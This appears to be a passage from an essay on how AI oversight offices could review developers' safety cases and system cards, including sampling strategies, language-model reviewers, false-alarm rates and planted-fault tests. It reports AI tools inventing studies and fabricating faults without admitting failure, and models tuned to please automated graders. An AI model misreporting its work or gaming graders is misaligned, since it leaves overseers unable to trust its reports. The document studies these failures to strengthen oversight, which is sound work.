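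The main argument for examining whole documents is that some faults can't be found by checking claims one at a time. A specialist assigned to check DeepMind's test results could have found them all correct without noticing that the tests left out most of the system. If the office checked only some claims, developers would also soon learn which ones it tended to choose and could prepare those more carefully than the rest.

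Choosing some claims at random makes the checks harder to predict. If a card has 200 checkable claims and ten are false, checking 20 at random has about a 66 percent chance of catching at least one false claim. But if only one claim is false and the whole safety argument depends on it, the chance of catching it is 10 percent. Random checks are a good test of a developer's general care but can easily miss a crucial error, so examiners should choose the crucial claims themselves.

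Neither method can select a claim that the developer left out. OSHA's practice of comparing survey answers with injury logs is a better model for finding omissions, because it starts from the records. An embedded assessor could draw twenty internal incidents at random and check whether the developer's risk report accounts for them.

Recent proposals for AI include triage of whole documents and of particular claims within them. Ziosi and colleagues advise California on how to sort incident reports. With Martino Lena's list of developers' value judgments, the European AI Office would know which claims to examine in every model report.

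An office could combine the two approaches. If it had time for four examinations as long as the 640-hour review of DeepMind's case, it could spend one on the document for the most capable new model, where a missed fault might do the most harm. That would leave 1,920 hours, or about 175 for selected claims in each of the other eleven documents.

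## Automated review: can language models do the reading?

Automated review means using software, now usually a language model, to read documents and flag faults, either to help human reviewers or to replace them. A language model can read a 319-page system card in minutes, but faster reading alone saves an overseer little time. In the example of an imaginary AI office, a review took 105 hours, 100 of them spent on checking, so a model that read instantly would save only five. Models would add much more capacity if they could do some of the checking or find faults that people miss.

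Whether language models can do the reading depends on the task. Finding a passage in a long file is easier than summarizing the file fairly, and comparing two numbers is easier than noticing that a third is missing. Judging whether a safety argument holds may be harder than any of these.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA gave its whole staff a language model called Elsa on June 2, 2025. According to the FDA's announcement, staff were already using it to speed up trial protocol reviews and scientific evaluations, and to pick targets for inspection. Elsa can also summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases.

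Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in a video that one reviewer now needed six minutes for work that used to take two to three days (BioSpace, *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*). Assuming eight-hour days, that is 160 to 240 times faster. Jinzhong Liu, a drug center official, had made a similar claim about an earlier pilot, but King & Spalding's *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* noted that the agency gave little detail about that pilot.

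Both claims are anecdotes, and neither seems to count the time needed to check the output. If a reviewer spent four hours checking what Elsa produced in six minutes, the job would still be about four to six times faster.

Elsa, the FDA's language model, turned out to need checking. In July 2025 CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said that it made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source who told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reported that the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the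 problem and compared Elsa to other language models.

Another reviewer had a better experience. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, compared the reports with international standards and confirmed the answers. A wrong answer would have been easy to spot because the reviewer had the reports at hand. An invented study takes longer to expose because somebody has to search for it and find nothing.

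The FDA has since given the software a bigger role. In December 2025 it announced plans to use AI agents in reviews of new products, inspections and office work. In March 2026 it moved Elsa to a different underlying model. Fox Rothschild's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* reports that staff used to give Elsa documents, but it now works directly on the agency's own data. Makary had stressed that using Elsa was optional, but by April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was telling Congress that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers used AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

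The project then lost its main sponsors when Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but an outside expert told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the work.

The FDA does not appear to have published an evaluation of how often Elsa is right. PharmaVoice reported that when the FDA launched Elsa, the founder of a medical software consultancy asked why an agency that expects companies to validate their products had not validated Elsa. The FDA says that its experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of Elsa. If they do, the agency already has most of the data it needs to calculate an error rate, which it could publish without revealing any company's secrets.

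Only 22 percent of disclosure reviewers at the SEC thought automation could work well, according to the inspector general's 2025 audit. The rest may have had older software in mind or worried about their jobs, but they also know better than most people how much of a review is routine.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Researchers can test an automated reviewer by planting errors in documents and counting how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including faulty statistics and causal conclusions that the study's design could not support. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how one paper's main measure was calculated.

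The table shows some of the systems that Litvak tested between March and June 2026. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial services for reviewing papers, and the others are general-purpose models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
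| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

With only 100 errors, a difference of a few between systems means little, and newer models have come out since. A University of Chicago research group got a similar result with papers from eight fields, where its best system found 71.6 percent of the planted errors.

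Different systems missed different errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

The computing needed to combine models is cheap. The nine general-purpose runs that Litvak lists cost less than $2 per paper in total. But they produced more than 3,200 comments on ten papers, or about 320 per paper before anyone removed the duplicates, and somebody has to decide which are right. Litvak did not measure how many were. The original papers had flaws of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error could be a false alarm or a real discovery.

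These tools are probably most useful for checking one part of a document against another. Refine.ink was among the best systems at finding statistical errors and internal contradictions. The Fable 5 card described alignment risk in conflicting ways, and an overseer might have caught this on the day of release by having several models compare the summary with each chapter.

### Missing passages and long files

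The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader should wonder whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak also cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document.

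Omissions matter a great deal in safety documents, as DeepMind's safety case and the summary of the Fable 5 card showed. An overseer can make some omissions easier to detect by giving a language model a checklist such as STREAM and asking where the document covers each item. Searching for specific items is easier than noticing a gap unprompted, but the model will still miss whatever the checklist leaves out.

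Long files can also lead a model to report faults that don't exist. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 academic papers with 180 planted faults (corrupted spellings, reversed meanings and absurd insertions). The model found 50 percent of the faults when it received one paper at a time and 60 percent in small batches, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. In large batches it found 2.8 percent. It also listed faults that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and did not report that it had failed to process everything.

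This was one model, and Google has since released a better one, so current systems may cope with larger batches. As a simple precaution, an overseer can still submit one document or chapter at a time, require an exact quotation with every alleged fault, and search the document for the quoted words. Splitting a card into chapters hides contradictions between them, so the overseer also needs a separate pass that compares chapters.

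### Judging research proposals

Models do worst at judging whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred.

Baig and colleagues also used a model to write the proposals. They started with 93 that researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

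Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more came from different expectations about which techniques would work or different views of what makes a proposal valuable. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 percent of the time.

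Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, agreed 60 percent of the time. Chance alone can move a score on 92 pairs by about ten percentage points in either direction, and if all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have been expected to score close to 60 percent. Luck may not fully explain the result, because Fable 5 scored only 48 percent when it reasoned less. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues counted both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

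Two weaknesses help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was calculated the same way, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. A model with this bias might also overrate a system card that covers every required heading but says little under any of them.

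TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions, which may be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources for a considered opinion. Reviewing a safety case also differs from judging a proposal, because the reviewer has test results to examine and can ask the developer questions. The low scores are a reason not to let a model decide alone whether an argument holds, but they don't show that its objections are useless to an expert who can weigh them.

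Models do much better when they can learn from experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much computing for its experiments, though the margin of error was wide. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

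In that test, the model could see from each result whether its idea had worked. Someone who only reads a system card gets no such feedback. An overseer might therefore gain more by having a model rerun a developer's tests than by asking for its opinion of the text. This would resemble how programs compared privacy policies with apps' code, but it requires access to the system or its test data, which most overseers don't have.

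### Software that checks a safety case

Safety engineers have proposed software that checks the structure of a safety case. The author enters the case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The program then looks for claims without support, arguments that assume their own conclusion, and defeaters that nobody has answered. It can also compare dates, so it could warn that somebody changed the bank chatbot's permissions after the 500 test conversations.

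Such a program follows fixed rules, so it will get the same result every time and won't invent a missing link. But most AI safety documents are in ordinary prose, and someone would have to convert them into a form the program can check. A language model could prepare a first version, but if it misread an argument, the program would check the wrong argument.

DeepMind's safety case illustrates what this software could and couldn't do. The software could have flagged that the case didn't define "severe harm" or describe the complete system. The reviewers spent much of their 640 hours on missing material like this, so an early warning might have saved a lot of time. But the conclusion did follow from the two premises, so the software would have found nothing wrong with the logic. The reviewers based their most serious objection on the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, and nothing in the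 structure of the case would have pointed the software to them. A language model might have suggested them, but an expert would have had to decide whether they were relevant.

### How many alarms are false

An automated reviewer can find most of the faults in a document and still waste its users' time with false alarms, because sound claims usually far outnumber false ones. Three quantities determine how useful its flags are: *f*, the share of claims that are false; *d*, the detection rate, or the share of false claims it flags; and *a*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of sound claims it flags.

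*Share of flags that are right = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)*

Suppose a system card has 200 checkable claims and ten are false. A model that detects 70 percent of false claims flags seven of the ten. If it also flags 10 percent of the 190 true claims, it raises 19 false alarms. The overseer gets 26 flags, and only 27 percent of them mark false claims.

| False claims, out of 200 | False-alarm rate | False claims flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
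|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| 10 | 1% | 7 | 1.9 | 79% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.7 | 19.9 | 3% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 26% |

Even the first row would greatly help an overseer. If each flag takes four hours to investigate, the 26 flags take 104 hours and expose seven false claims. Checking 26 claims at random would take as long and expose one or two. Checking all 200 claims would take 800 hours.

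The results are much less encouraging in the third row, where a careful developer's card contains one false claim. The model would raise about 20 false alarms and have a 30 percent chance of missing the false claim. After a few cards like this, an examiner may stop taking the flags seriously, as the OCC's examiners seem to have done with JPMorgan's breach reports.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent nearly triples the share of correct flags in the first case and raises it almost eightfold in the case with one false claim. An overseer could lower the rate by investigating only the faults that two different models flag, but would then miss faults that only one of them finds. That could be a poor trade when a missed fault might be dangerous. The overseer could instead investigate every flag on the few claims that the safety argument depends on, and only the faults that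 both models flag in the rest.

### Pleasing the reader, shared blind spots and misplaced trust

If overseers rely on language models, developers may start writing for those models. A company that knows which model will read its documents could revise a draft until the model no longer flags a problem, without fixing the problem itself. This could happen even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because AI systems that help write the documents may have learned in training to produce text that scores well with automated graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but companies could be using that model to draft reports now. Overseers can reduce the risk by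 keeping their choice of models private, changing it from time to time, and having people read a random sample of the documents that the models passed.

Another danger is that when one family of models both writes and reviews a document, the reviewer may miss whatever the writer failed to consider. Two reviewers that each catch 70 percent of the faults will together catch 91 percent if their misses are unrelated, but still only 70 percent if they miss the same faults. In Litvak's test, repeated runs of one model added almost nothing, while combining different models helped a lot. An overseer should therefore use at least one model from a company other than the developer under review, though models from different companies can still share a weakness, as the seven missed omissions showed.

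People may also trust the software too much. Suppose an examiner working alone catches 40 percent of the faults and a model catches 70 percent. If the examiner reads as carefully as before and the two miss faults independently, together they catch 82 percent. If the examiner only follows up the model's flags, they catch at most 70 percent, and the examiner's chance of finding an omission that the model never flags falls from 40 percent to zero.

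Telling examiners to verify everything is unlikely to prevent this if the office adopted the software to save time. Examiners could instead write down their own doubts before seeing the model's list, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did before comparing notes. They would still have to do the five hours of reading that automation would have spared them, but their judgment would stay independent, and the office would learn how often the model misses something a person finds.

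### Testing an automated reviewer with planted faults

An overseer could test how well a model reviews safety documents before trusting it. Its staff would take copies of documents that experts have already examined closely, plant faults in some of them, and have the model review them all. The share of planted faults that the model finds would give its detection rate. Experts would then investigate the model's other flags to estimate its false-alarm rate. This last step is the expensive one, and Litvak left it out.

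The planted faults should resemble the ones that matter in practice. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes some useful examples. One kind of error changes a number in the abstract so that it no longer matches the results, for instance by turning a 2.25-fold speedup into a 2.5-fold one. Another reverses a statement about the method, so that a model is trained and tested on the same data in one section and on separate sets in another. Shah (2025), in *FLAWS*, used 713 pairs of papers and errors, and each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. To get credit, a model had to identify the error and locate it in the text.

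For system cards, testers could delete the finding that most weakens a conclusion, describe a grading method that differs from the one in the test records, or copy an old argument about human monitoring into a card for a much faster model. They should report the results for each kind of fault separately, because a model that catches 95 percent of mismatched numbers and 5 percent of omissions would average 50 percent, which is misleading about both.

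The test also needs enough faults to measure the detection rate precisely. If a model finds 14 out of 20, its measured rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. If it finds 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 percent. Human examiners should review the same documents for comparison, since a model that finds 70 percent of the faults does better than examiners who find 40 percent but worse than examiners who find 90 percent.

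Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain:

*Estimated real faults = real faults confirmed ÷ share of planted faults found*

If a model finds 70 percent of the planted faults and experts confirm 14 real ones among its flags, the documents probably contain about 20 real faults (14 / 0.7), of which about six are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers. If the model never finds a certain kind of fault, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate for that kind.

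The overseer should keep test documents secret, because developers could otherwise use them to prepare and future models might learn them in training. It should also repeat the test whenever the software changes. A detection rate measured for Elsa in February 2026 would have been weak evidence of its performance in April, after the FDA had replaced the underlying model.
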